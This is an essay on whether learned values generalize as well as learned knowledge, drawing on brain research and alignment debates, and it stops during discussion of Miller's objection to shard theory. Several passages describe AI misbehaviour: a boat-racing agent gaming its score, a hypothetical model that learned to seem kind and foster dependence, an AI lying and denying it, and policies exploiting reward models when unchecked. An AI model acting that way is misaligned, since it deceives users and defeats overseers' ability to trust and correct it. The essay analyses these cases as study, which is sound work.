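# Whether learned values generalize as well as learned knowledge in the same learner

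## What is being compared: learned facts, learned values and fixed reward circuits

A creature that learns picks up both values and beliefs about how the world works. Its values are the things it seeks or avoids and, in people, ideas such as fairness, friendship and cruelty that shape their behavior. Researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether learned values carry over to unfamiliar situations as reliably as learned facts do.

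A purchasing manager might move abroad for work and, in her second week, have a supplier hand her an envelope of cash and wish her a happy new year. She has never encountered this before, so she has to work out what it means. Every supplier may do it, or it may be the first instalment of a bribe. She also has to decide whether keeping the money would be honest. Her knowledge of holidays, business and people who want contracts helps her interpret the situation. To judge it, she has a concept of honesty that she learned as a child from situations involving biscuits and homework.

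She learned both with largely the same part of her brain. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, seems to work with several other structures as one general learning system, called the cortical learner here, that begins life with little specific content. Generalization is how well something learned in one range of situations works in situations outside it. If the cortical learner can generalize what she knows about gifts to a kind of gift she has never seen, one might expect it to generalize honesty just as well. Values might generalize less well because they also depend on innate circuits elsewhere in the brain, which make anything matter to her in the first place.

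### World model, reward function and value function

The debate's terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward and punishment. The example of a child hearing an ice-cream van is enough to explain them.

Over a summer, a child learns that a certain chime means a van, that the van stops by the park, and that coins buy ice cream there. These facts are part of her world model, which is what a learner has picked up about how things are and what leads to what, and uses to predict and plan. When she tastes the ice cream, innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat with a reward signal. The reward function is the rule that produces such signals during learning. In animals, it consists of innate drives such as pain and hunger. By August, the chime alone delights her because she has learned to estimate how good it is to hear it, given what it tends to lead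 to. This learned estimate is her value function, and it makes her run to the park while the reward is still ten minutes away.

In the standard mathematics, the learner corrects its estimates with a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) and V(next) are the estimated values of the present and next situations, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose an ice cream is worth 10 units and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. On the first day the child expects nothing at the van window, so the taste produces an error of +10 and her estimate for standing at the window rises. On later days that higher estimate raises her estimate for the chime, since the chime leads to the window. If the van sells out when she expects 10, the error is −10 and her estimate for the window drops. Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience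 and AI, notes in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error.

The error pulls the value function towards the reward function. Nothing in the formula pulls the reward function towards anything else.

### The part that learns and the part that is largely innate

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, gives a detailed account of where these functions sit in the brain in a chapter of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that he revised in January 2026. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its early output is useless to the animal and becomes useful through experience. This part includes the cortex, the hippocampus (which stores memories), the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem deep in the head, does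 not learn in this way. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem. Fixed reward circuitry refers to the circuits in it that compute the reward function.

The contents of these circuits look more like a long list of special rules than a model of the world. For example, one rule raises goosebumps when the animal is cold. Another responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and cutting back on growth and fertility. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar learning algorithms, and the squirrel becomes good at burying nuts and the human at gaining status largely because different reward signals trained them.

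This division helps explain why mammals have two visual systems, one in the cortex and an older, mostly innate one, the superior colliculus, in the brainstem. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field is often a diving bird, and mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects the blob and makes the mouse run. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have attached this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex forms its own categories from experience and no gene can specify in advance which cortical neurons will end up representing birds. The innate reaction therefore needs its own crude detector. Values raise the same problem, since no gene can specify which neurons will come to represent honesty either. The central problem in Byrnes's theory is how the brain achieves grounding, the link by which a learned concept comes to trigger the fixed reward circuitry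 or to have value through it.

This division of the brain resembles Paul MacLean's "triune brain", a 1960s theory that evolution stacked newer layers on a reptilian core, which neuroscientists have since discarded. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects its evolutionary history, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple forerunners of both parts. The proportions have changed since then. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of brain volume in frogs, 45 per cent in crocodiles, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans.

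Cell atlases provide a different kind of evidence. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues counted how many cell types were needed to account for 95 per cent of the mapped spots in each structure. The midbrain was the most diverse of twelve main regions, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem. Many biologists had expected the cortex to be the most diverse. Richard Masland, extrapolating from the retina, had thought the cortex might hold as many as 1,000 types.

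Chen and Macosko (2026) propose in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that learning tissue can grow by copying. What a patch of cortex ends up doing depends mostly on its inputs, so the same few kinds of cell can serve for faces, music or arithmetic, and the number of types grows far more slowly than the number of neurons. Each innate function, however, needs its own hardware, so below the cortex the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons. Swallowing, for example, takes dozens of muscles in a precise order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach, and an animal that had to learn it by trial and error would choke. If they are right, the diversity of cell types in a region is a rough measure of how much evolution has specified there, and most of that specification is in the parts that Byrnes assigns to steering.

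The pattern probably extends to primates, though the data are more limited. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as tremendously heterogeneous but covers only small portions of them. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports that in humans, a very mixed class of "splatter neurons" is most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain and least common in the telencephalon.

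The cell-type argument provides some support, but the counts depend on where one draws the line between types. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues sorted the mouse brain's neurons into 5,205 clusters and found that the many types in the lower brain resemble one another more closely than the fewer types above them. Single areas of cortex also contain more clusters than many single nuclei below it. More basically, cell types measure innate content only indirectly. Genes might wire a few kinds of cell into quite specific circuits, so a region with few cell types could still have a good deal built in from the start. The explanation is also not wholly independent of the theory it supports, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

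Stimulation gives more direct evidence about what the deep circuits do. Chen and Macosko report that activating particular groups of cells in rodents produces thirst, itch, nausea or the felt need for air. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. So these structures contribute to social and moral feeling as well as hunger. They are also less fixed than their name suggests, because puberty, body fat and social rank alter the relative strength of the drives. This change is more like resetting a dial than learning something new.

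The largest uncertainty is how the two parts connect. Shame in front of an admired colleague requires a concept of a colleague, which the hypothalamus does not have. Marblestone, who favours the theory, concedes in Asterisk that nobody has yet worked out the biology of how specific social instincts arise from these circuits. He thinks testing the proposals properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

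### Knowing, caring and acting

The phrase "learned values" covers several things that don't always occur together. The purchasing manager may know that keeping the envelope would count as dishonest, she may care, in that the thought of keeping it repels her, and she may hand it back. But she might also know it is dishonest and not care, care but keep the money because refusing would be embarrassing, or return it only because she fears the auditors.

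Behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what someone values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. What people say they value is no better a guide. The AI and neuroscience researcher Beren Millidge observes in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that people act against the values they profess in all sorts of circumstances.

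A value concept is a learned concept, such as honesty or cruelty, that can guide choice if the learner cares about it. Definitions differ on whether caring is part of having a value. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* includes it, because it treats human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. On this view, a manager who understood honesty but felt nothing about it would have the concept but not the value. Much of the disagreement over generalization arises because optimists mostly have evidence that learners understand value concepts, while pessimists mostly worry about whether learners care about them.

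### Three standards of success

Suppose the manager decides that the envelope is a harmless custom. If the supplier turns up a month later expecting a contract, she will notice that she was wrong. She cannot learn from a comparable event that she has misapplied honesty. Someone has to judge that against a standard. People use one of three, often without saying which: the agent's own reflection, the reward function, or the intention of whoever designed or trained the agent.

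Suppose she keeps the money and her colleagues like her more for it. Judged by the reward function, she has extended honesty to the new case well, because doing so has brought approval and ease and no distress. Judged by her parents' intention, she has failed, because they are the nearest thing she has to designers of this value, and they meant to teach her never to take money from people she does business with. Her own reflection could go either way. After a week's thought, she may decide that a gift everybody receives buys nothing and that her parents' rule suited another country, or she may feel ashamed.

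Machines provide starker cases. Chen and Macosko describe an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by spinning in circles and collecting power-ups, because this scored more than finishing the race. The program did very well by its reward function but was useless for what its designers had in mind. There is no reason to think that it reflected at all.

Even a clear standard may become unclear in a sufficiently strange situation. *Value generalisation theory of change* uses the example of the instruction "prevent human suffering", which everyone understands in ordinary cases. But people framed this goal using a particular picture of what humans and suffering are, and it may no longer have a definite meaning when a new picture with new features replaces the old one. The essay calls this "model splintering". A factual concept can splinter too, but a person who revises it can still check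 which version predicts better.

### The feedback argument

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares based an argument on this difference. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky made the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, and Soares developed it in a separate essay. It concerns capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, and alignment, meaning whether the system pursues what its designers wanted.

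According to this argument, there is close to one right set of beliefs about the world, because there is only one world. A learner with a false belief makes false predictions, and training corrects whatever produced them. The correction usually fits with everything else the learner knows. Goals have no comparable correction. Very many goals are possible, and a number of them are stable, meaning that an agent who held them would still endorse them after thinking them over. Suppose training produces a goal that matches the designers' wishes in every case they tested but departs from them elsewhere. In those other cases, the agent still predicts well, plans well and achieves its goal, so from its own point of view nothing has gone wrong.

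Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which a learning process can stumble on, and that alignment has no such core. Soares compares good thinking to a well that many different kinds of training will slide a system into. He argues that the system's aim is still free to vary, and that nothing of similar strength pulls it towards human wishes. They therefore conclude that capabilities, once they generalize far at all, generalize further than alignment. Their main real-life example is natural selection, which produced people who can reach the Moon and who have little interest in maximizing their number of descendants.

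*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, compares two hypothetical models. The first has wrongly learned that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. Eventually its code fails to compile or its simulated bridge behaves absurdly, and the model tracks down the mistake for its own purposes. The second was meant to learn kindness but learned instead to seem kind and to make people dependent on it. It may well notice this, but whether it then changes depends on what it already values, because the flaw doesn't make its work fail as the false belief about logarithms did.

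The argument is persuasive when success means doing what the designer intended and the designer is no longer watching. It is much weaker when success is measured by the reward function, because a mistaken value estimate gets corrected as long as reward signals keep coming, as the child's did when the van sold out. Training can also correct quite subtle faults. The discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more* gives the example of an AI that says it hates dogs and then denies having said so. A trainer can change the system by penalizing the lie, but only after catching it. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that the designer's intention affects the learner only through the signals the designer manages to send.

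Reflection is a harder case for both sides. A person who wants to be honest, and not merely to follow her present idea of honesty, can treat her own lapses as errors and correct them. The Goodfire essay grants that an AI might acquire a similar wish to value what its trainers intended, but says someone would first have to instill that wish cleanly. Soares says in advance that an AI's skill at answering moral questions would tell him little either way, because an AI can understand morality without aiming to follow it. This is a fair point, but he acknowledges that it means people who doubt the argument now are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late.

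### The two views

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge argues that values should extend at least as far as the skills that serve them. People talk about values all the time, so a learner that builds a good model of the human world picks up value concepts with little extra learning. Judging an outcome is also easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Engineers use this when they train AI systems with a reward model, a component that scores outputs and is often only a small addition to a large network that already represents the situation. Small children can also tell that they dislike a new situation long before they can do much about it, but this example shows less than Millidge wants, since their protests may owe as much to innate drives as to any learned concept. Millidge acknowledges that a system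 that optimizes hard against a reward model may find the places where the model is wrong, and he does not claim to fully understand how values get into the part of an agent that acts from trained habit.

Someone who holds the opposing view can accept nearly all of this. The cortical learner may form an excellent concept of honesty and recognize honesty where nobody has pointed it out. But caring about honesty depends on a link between that concept and the reward circuits, or in an AI the training signals, which do not contain the concept. Experience formed this link in familiar cases, and events do not test it in other cases the way they test a prediction. As the learner's knowledge grows, it meets more situations in which what is honest and what is rewarded can differ. The manager could then understand exactly what the envelope is and keep it without a qualm.

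## Millidge's account: values are learned concepts in the cortex

Millidge thinks that someone who has a concept of honesty can fairly easily come to care about honesty. In his 2023 essay, he argues that values such as honesty are concepts in the cortex that people learn mainly from what others say and do, and that a modest amount of reward then makes these concepts attractive. Innate drives help, but they supply little of the content. On this view, studying the purchasing manager's culture would reveal more about her values than studying her hypothalamus. Millidge warns that the proposal goes well beyond what neuroscience has established and is almost certainly wrong in many details, but he stands by its core.

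### How a concept becomes a value

The cortex constantly predicts what it will see and hear next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Predicting well requires compression, so the cortex forms concepts for whatever recurs. Millidge treats these concepts as points in a high-dimensional space where similar things lie close together and directions have meaning. The usual illustration is Word2vec, a 2013 program that learned a position for each word from the words around it in text. Subtracting "man" from the position of "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Millidge thinks concepts in the cortex behave roughly this way.

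A child who wants to predict people soon needs value concepts. If she knows that an uncle is honest, she can better predict what he will do with a wallet he finds. She also learns these concepts when adults judge one another aloud or teach her deliberately. By the time she grows up, her value concepts are fairly crisp and mostly match those of her peers. Millidge calls them "linguistic", his term for abstract concepts in general, because language does so much to shape them and pass them on. These concepts alone need not motivate her at all. She could predict that the neighbours will call something cruel without feeling any urge to avoid it herself.

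Reward makes the concepts motivating. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, receive the cortex's concepts as input and learn from dopamine signals which situations and actions lead to reward. Adults praise the child for owning up and scold her for lying. Words like "good" already have pleasant associations, and in her culture honesty is closely associated with them. A simple rule that marks some regions of the concept space as good and others as bad can therefore cover many cases. Millidge calls this rule a reward model, but in the terms of the ice-cream example it is a value function, because it is a learned estimate.

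The estimate can then start to work like a reward. The regions that produce dopamine receive signals from the cortex as well as from the innate circuits, and Millidge thinks the cortical signals can override a crude innate fear response, as when someone sees a snake and realizes it is a photograph. The cortex could also use this connection to add rewards. Honesty is a learned category that no innate circuit could recognize, but if the manager thinks of herself as having acted honestly, the thought itself may produce a little reward, which trains her to think and act that way again.

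The last step in Millidge's account is planning. A starving person has little doubt about what to do next, but hunger and cold give no guidance to someone who is fed and warm. Millidge proposes that in this situation the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, queries the world model for what to do. The world model has learned from many examples how honest buyers and good neighbours behave, so it can predict what such a person would do here, and the fed and warm person then does the same. Millidge thinks this is why social roles govern so much of life in comfortable times and tend to collapse when they threaten people's basic needs. Byrnes objects that a well-fed person still wants status. Millidge agrees, and adds that what earns status depends largely on culture.

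This last step doesn't explain why the manager asks what she should do with the envelope rather than what a successful crook would do with it. Her world model can also predict what the crook would do, and may do so just as accurately, so the quality of her predictions can't be the reason. The reason might be habit, or the reward that her upbringing attached to the word "should".

### The arithmetic of approval

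Millidge gives his model in words. Its simplest mathematical form is

value = w · φ(x)

Here x is a situation, and the function φ (phi) turns it into a list of numbers, one for each feature the learner can represent. The value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight in the list w. Prediction shapes φ, and reward sets w.

A brain would have a vast number of features, but two are enough to show how this works: how much something helps others, and how much the manager loses by it. Suppose that as a child she carried a neighbour's bag, at (0.5, 0.1), and got thanks worth 0.9. She also lost a favourite toy, at (0, 1), which felt like −1. The only weights that fit both experiences are w = (2, −1).

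Forty years later she reads about people who give a kidney to a stranger. Her world model puts this at (1.0, 0.8), since it helps the recipient a great deal but is also a great burden on the donor. The value is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.2. She admires it more than carrying bags, although nobody has ever rewarded her for giving away an organ. If she then learns that the operation is safer than she thought, and the burden falls to 0.5, the value rises to 1.5. Her moral judgement has changed although she has learned only a medical fact. This is the best case for the view that values generalize as well as knowledge does, because here they generalize through that knowledge.

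The score depends heavily on which features carry a weight. If a hospital takes the kidney from an unwilling prisoner, the patient benefits just as much and the manager gives up nothing. That option is at (1.0, 0) and scores 2.0, which is better than the gift. Her world model surely represents the use of force, but this doesn't affect the score unless force also has a weight. Millidge could reply that she has hated bullying since she was five, so the weight is already there, and that an adult rarely meets a situation that is new in every respect. That seems right about the prisoner, but it is less reassuring about anything important that her upbringing never covered.

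The same arithmetic can also go wrong when every feature has its weight. A political party might spend months printing its slogan beside pictures of a children's hospital. The slogan means nothing to the manager at first, so it sits at (0, 0) and has a value of 0. But a predictor learns which things appear together, so the slogan moves towards the hospital in her concept space and ends up at (0.4, 0). Its value is now 0.8, although nobody has given her an argument or a reward and w has not changed. Her world model is still accurate, since the slogan does predict pictures of the hospital.

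Millidge thinks much propaganda works this way. He thinks the same mechanism also explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated issues tend to cluster, since those around them keep mentioning the issues together and approval of one spreads to the next. He considers the weakness unavoidable in any learner that keeps revising its concepts by prediction and gets rewards too rarely to check each judgement separately. He also doubts it is always a fault, because siding with one's allies may often have served people better than working everything out from first principles.

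Experience can correct the slogan's value, but the correction also affects other ways of helping people. In the standard method for a linear value function, each weight changes by the prediction error times the feature times a learning rate. Suppose the party wins but does nothing worthwhile, and the learning rate is 0.5. The error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the weight on helping others drops by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, to 1.84. This slightly lowers the slogan's value, but it also lowers the value of giving a kidney from 1.2 to 1.04. The mistake was in where φ placed the slogan, but the update made her value helping people slightly less.

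### Sotala's version

In 2016, Sotala had derived his definition of values from a similar theory. In his version, the concepts abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, and the good or bad feeling attached to each concept encodes its value. He also expects these feelings to spread. Someone who is assaulted may come to dread the street where it happened. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion that could bring an invitation there. The child's delight spread in a similar way, from the ice cream back to the chime. The slogan is a different case because it only appeared alongside the hospital and never led to it.

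Emotions could help values spread to quite new cases. Sotala draws on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion responds to what an event means to a person rather than to its physical features. The death of a parent and the birth of a child have little in common physically, yet either can cause sadness if a person sees it as the loss of something precious. A man who hoped to clone himself will also be sad if he believes he has lost the chance, though evolution could hardly have prepared anyone for that situation.

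Millidge thinks prediction mostly shapes the concept space, though he grants that goals influence what people attend to and hence what they learn. Sotala expects reward to shape the concepts themselves, citing an AI that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the system represented screens with similar expected rewards in similar ways even when they looked different, and it represented lookalike screens differently when their expected rewards differed. But that system learned by reinforcement, whereas people learn most of what they know about the world without any particular reward, so Millidge is probably closer to the truth about people. The difference matters for generalization because a learner whose concepts come from reward may miss distinctions that never affected its reward, while one whose concepts come from prediction will notice them but may still give them no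 weight.

Sotala also gives a good historical example of people applying a value to a new situation. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let any farmer sue an airline for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the narrower idea of ownership won because it took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. People could see which part of ownership to keep because they knew why they valued it. A bare preference for owning the sky could not have settled the matter. Judged by people's own reflection, the value generalized well.

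Sotala acknowledges that his proposal isn't specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires that they endorse. It also fails to predict the known result that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. Any theory in which people evaluate things only through feeling has trouble explaining that result.

### Is judging easier than doing?

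Millidge's 2024 essay builds on a passing remark in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which describes how to train a language model on human preferences using a reward model as an inexpensive substitute for human raters. Earlier work had found that such substitutes improved the models trained with them. Dong, Xiong and colleagues conjectured, without testing it, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the policy, the part of the system that produces the answers. Millidge gives five arguments for a more general claim, that a learner's ability to judge outcomes will extend further than its ability to bring them about. Even if he is right, a learner that judges outcomes well might understand values without holding them.

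He first argues that reward models are small and work well although engineers rarely put serious effort into them. But only the part added to the underlying network is small. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that engineers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy. Effort has also turned out to matter. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports on reward models that had their own pre-training. A small Llama model trained with a 7-billion-parameter version scored 72.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, against 41.2 when trained with a 72-billion-parameter rival. Some judgements are also hard for reward models. The one that Dong and colleagues built chose the better of two answers 99.4 per cent of the time on ordinary chat but only 65.1 per cent on hard chat, where random guessing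 would score 50.

In a more telling experiment, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of attaching a reward to a network, which can use the same network and training data. An explicit reward model computes w · φ(x), applying a list of weights to the network's internal representation of an answer. An implicit one scores an answer by how much training has raised the probability of its exact words. The researchers trained both to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and both learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, almost completely reversing the preference.

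This supports Millidge's account of how values spread, since weights on a good representation carried over to words the model had never seen in training. It supports his opponents at least as much, because both designs started with the same knowledge, and whether the preference survived a change of wording depended entirely on how training had attached it. The explicit design also did no better than the implicit one when Razin and colleagues trained models on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code. And a reward model may understand what people prefer, but it only gives scores and doesn't act, so its success can't show that an agent trained with its help will care about the same things.

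Millidge also argues that uncertainty about whether an outcome is good is easier to handle than uncertainty about how to do something. An agent that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad and avoid it, and will usually come to little harm. An agent that is unsure how to do something has to explore to find out. He grants that avoiding uncertain outcomes is often a poor policy for an agent that needs to explore, but he thinks it is sensible for a powerful AI.

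This kind of caution avoids some bad generalizations by giving up on generalization. Suppose the manager subtracts 1.5 from the value of anything as unfamiliar as organ donation. Donating a kidney drops from 1.2 to −0.3, so she now disapproves of one of the more generous things a person can do. The slogan keeps its 0.8, because months of posters have made it familiar. The rule also requires an agent that can recognize unfamiliar situations and already wants to avoid doing harm in them. So it is advice about how to build an agent that holds values, and isn't evidence that a learner will come to hold them.

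The argument that checking is easier than finding is stronger. A Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Anyone can quickly check a proposed route, but finding one in a large network can be extremely hard. Razin and colleagues trained a small language model to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. When trained as an implicit reward model, which can also generate answers, it judged 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly but produced no correct routes.

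Swamy and colleagues found signs of the same asymmetry in a more practical setting. They asked why it helps to train a reward model first and then train the policy against it, when the extra step can only lose information from the original data. They proved that this method and training the policy directly on the data perform equally well under idealized conditions, then used text summarization experiments to test explanations for the difference seen in practice. The results best supported the explanation that a simple reward model is easier to learn than a good policy, and that the reward model then narrows the search to policies it scores highly.

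Routes and proofs, however, have a definite test. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a dependable judge: its verdicts track the truth, judging an answer takes far less work than producing one, and a learner trained to win its approval can't systematically get falsehoods approved. It argues that such judges exist only where formal rules settle the matter, as in proofs, running programs and games. Human raters and learned reward models fail the third condition when a learner is trained hard enough to win their approval. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for honesty. Judging a plan also requires prediction. The manager, for example, can't tell whether accepting the envelope is harmless until she has worked out what the supplier will want next month.

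Some value judgements still seem easy. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes illustrates Millidge's point by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Byrnes, however, already objects to plagues. A learner with no such objection could work out just as easily that people would be horrified, so the ease of the judgement is evidence that a learner understands what people value, but not that it cares.

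Millidge's remaining arguments are about people. He says that nearly all human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. This is hard to reconcile with his essay from the year before, in which people routinely come to approve of things because somebody repeated them in the right company. Such mistakes are also hard to count. A voter won over by a slogan doesn't think she has made a mistake, because she judges her values by those same values. And not knowing what one wants looks like a failure to extend one's values to a new situation, which would count against Millidge's argument.

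The screaming two-year-old in Millidge's example clearly cares, but innate drives may account for the scream. A better example would be a toddler who objects to an unfamiliar kind of unfairness towards somebody else, because it is hard to see what innate mechanism would detect that. Millidge's examples from machines show learned judgement but not caring, so neither they nor the toddler example shows that caring is learned.

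### Pressure on the judge

Millidge's worry about optimizing hard against a judge applies to any agent that picks the plan it values most, since it will tend to pick plans it has overvalued. People also optimize against their own judgment. If the manager wants to keep the cash, she can try different descriptions of the envelope (a custom, a courtesy, something it would be rude to refuse) until one seems honest to her, and the cleverer she is, the more descriptions she will think of.

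How much damage this does depends on the kind of search. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates picking the best of 4,096 candidates with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The choice still achieves half the improvement a perfect judge would have achieved, which seems tolerable. Training a policy against a fixed reward model can be much worse. The same paper cites experiments in which the reward model's scores kept rising while the true quality of the answers rose and then fell. The simulated judge's errors are random, but a policy in training can move towards whatever kind of answer the reward model overrates most.

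Training can move a policy a long way from its starting model. Dong and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's early work on Claude in which the trained model made its answers, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as probable as the starting model had. A reward model that learned from the starting model's answers may not have been trained on anything like the ones it now has to judge, so engineers usually add a penalty for straying too far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists other remedies, such as combining several reward models or collecting fresh judgements on the policy's new answers. It also reports that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a new one. These measures help, but fresh judgements require somebody who can still tell good answers from bad, and the feedback argument was about cases where nobody is checking.

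### Which feature earned the reward?

Millidge's other reservation is about instilling the right values in the first place. In 2023 he divided the task of aligning an AI into three parts: giving it good concepts of human values, getting reinforcement learning to attach to those concepts, and making the result withstand pressure. He expected the concepts to come almost automatically as models grew. He was least sure about the second part, which still puzzled him in 2024, although he thought it trivial to get an agent that plans with a world model to plan for a stated goal.

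He describes the difficulty as one of assigning credit. A learner that receives a reward has to work out whether it came for following a value or for something else that happened to be true at the time. Suppose two new features, being honest and pleasing people, always went together in the manager's childhood. Every honest act had the values (1, 1) on these features and earned a reward of 1. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) would all have predicted her childhood rewards without error.

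Then the supplier hands her the envelope. Returning it is honest but will please nobody, so it sits at (1, 0). It is worth 1 to her if her weights are (1, 0), 0.5 if they are (0.5, 0.5), and 0 if she learned to value only pleasing people. She may understand honesty equally well in all three cases. A sharper concept of honesty would help her see that the honest act here is not the one that pleases people, but it wouldn't change the weights she learned in childhood.

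Millidge has two reasons for hope. He expects value concepts to take up more of the concept space as a learner becomes more capable, which should make them easier to target with rewards. He also thinks trainers can say in plain language what a reward was for, much as parents explain that the biscuit was for owning up and not for looking sorry. Such an explanation tells the child which feature her parents had in mind. But to change what she cares about, it must also change the weights in her brain, and Millidge doesn't say how that would happen.

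## Byrnes's account: fixed circuits must be tied to learned concepts

Millidge leaves open how a change in what someone understands becomes a change in what she cares about, and Byrnes starts from that question. Suppose the purchasing manager reads in an email from home that a friend's mother has died. She has not seen anyone cry and has only text on a screen, but within a second she feels wretched for her friend and wants to phone.

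Byrnes thinks this feeling involves a negative reward signal from fixed reward circuitry in her hypothalamus and brainstem. That circuitry can't read and has no concept of a friend, a mother or a death. In much of his work on human values, Byrnes tries to explain how it reacts anyway.

### Concepts with no fixed address

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes a person's world model as a vast store of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some pattern in the manager's cortex represents her friend's grief, and that pattern must somehow connect to the reward circuitry.

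Byrnes argues in the chapter *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that genes can't wire those particular neurons to an innate circuit, just as they can't do so for the neurons for birds or honesty. A learning process needs a signal that marks some guesses as right and others as wrong, so anyone who appeals to learning must also explain where the brain gets that signal. Byrnes allows that the problem may have no solution, which would mean he is wrong that the cortex learns from scratch, but he doesn't expect that outcome.

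Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers, make a similar argument from engineering. Turner imagines a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training starts, the programmer would have to write code that will later find the AI's concept of a tree, but nobody knows where in the network that concept will form or what it will look like. Genes would have the same difficulty locating a person's concept of death, or the thought of cheating on a partner. Sights and sounds are easier. Nerve fibres from the eye, for example, arrive at predictable places, so genes could build a detector for cute faces.

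People who are blind from birth develop a very different layout of concepts in the brain, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss theirs. Turner therefore argues that a shared location for concepts can't explain why blind people care about others. He puts the chance that genes have direct access to several thoughts of this kind at about 3 per cent.

Turner and Pope's own explanation of values, shard theory, holds that reward strengthens whatever mental activity led to it. A toddler who tastes juice becomes more likely, in similar situations, to repeat what got her the juice. Over time she acquires a "shard", a learned influence that becomes active around juice and favours plans that end in drinking some. A shard for friends could form in the same way from smiles, warmth and play. Genes would then need to supply only fairly crude rewards, and the values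 themselves would be learned.

Pope adds a reason to expect such values to survive changes in a person's picture of the world, which is that people use several overlapping pictures at once. A child loves her dog long before she learns that dogs are made of cells, and learning this adds to her old picture of the dog without replacing it. This is a sensible answer to the worry about "model splintering" for cases like this. It helps less when the old picture doesn't determine how to judge a new case.

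A rival answer comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain mainly predicts its own inputs. Evolution had built elaborate controls for hunger and danger long before the cortex existed. The cortex then learned partly by predicting signals from the body, so on this view its concepts are already tied to the older controls, and just thinking of an armed stranger sets off fear. Turner agreed that he should have said more about the older circuitry, but asked what evidence there was that it gave genes access to abstract concepts.

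### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought shard theory gave genes far too small a role. Differences in people's values are partly heritable, and the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise from childhood to adulthood. Miller argued that if genes only set up a crude reward system before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall with age. Brain-imaging studies also find genetic influence throughout the brain, including the cortex. He also thought the argument about addresses was too broad, because it would rule out hearts and retinas, which evolution produces without any means of scanning a finished one.

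Byrnes found the rise in heritability unsurprising. He imagined Alice, whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but who never hears any during her sheltered childhood. As an adult, she has met more people, read more and lived in more places, so she is much more likely to have come across the ideas that suit her. Byrnes also accepted that genes lay down the large-scale wiring of the cortex and that drives change with age, as they do at puberty. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a given trait, including values, and he said that shard theory concerns how they do so. Mathematical ability is similarly heritable, although evolution can hardly have installed any mathematics.

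These replies seem right to me as far as heritability goes.

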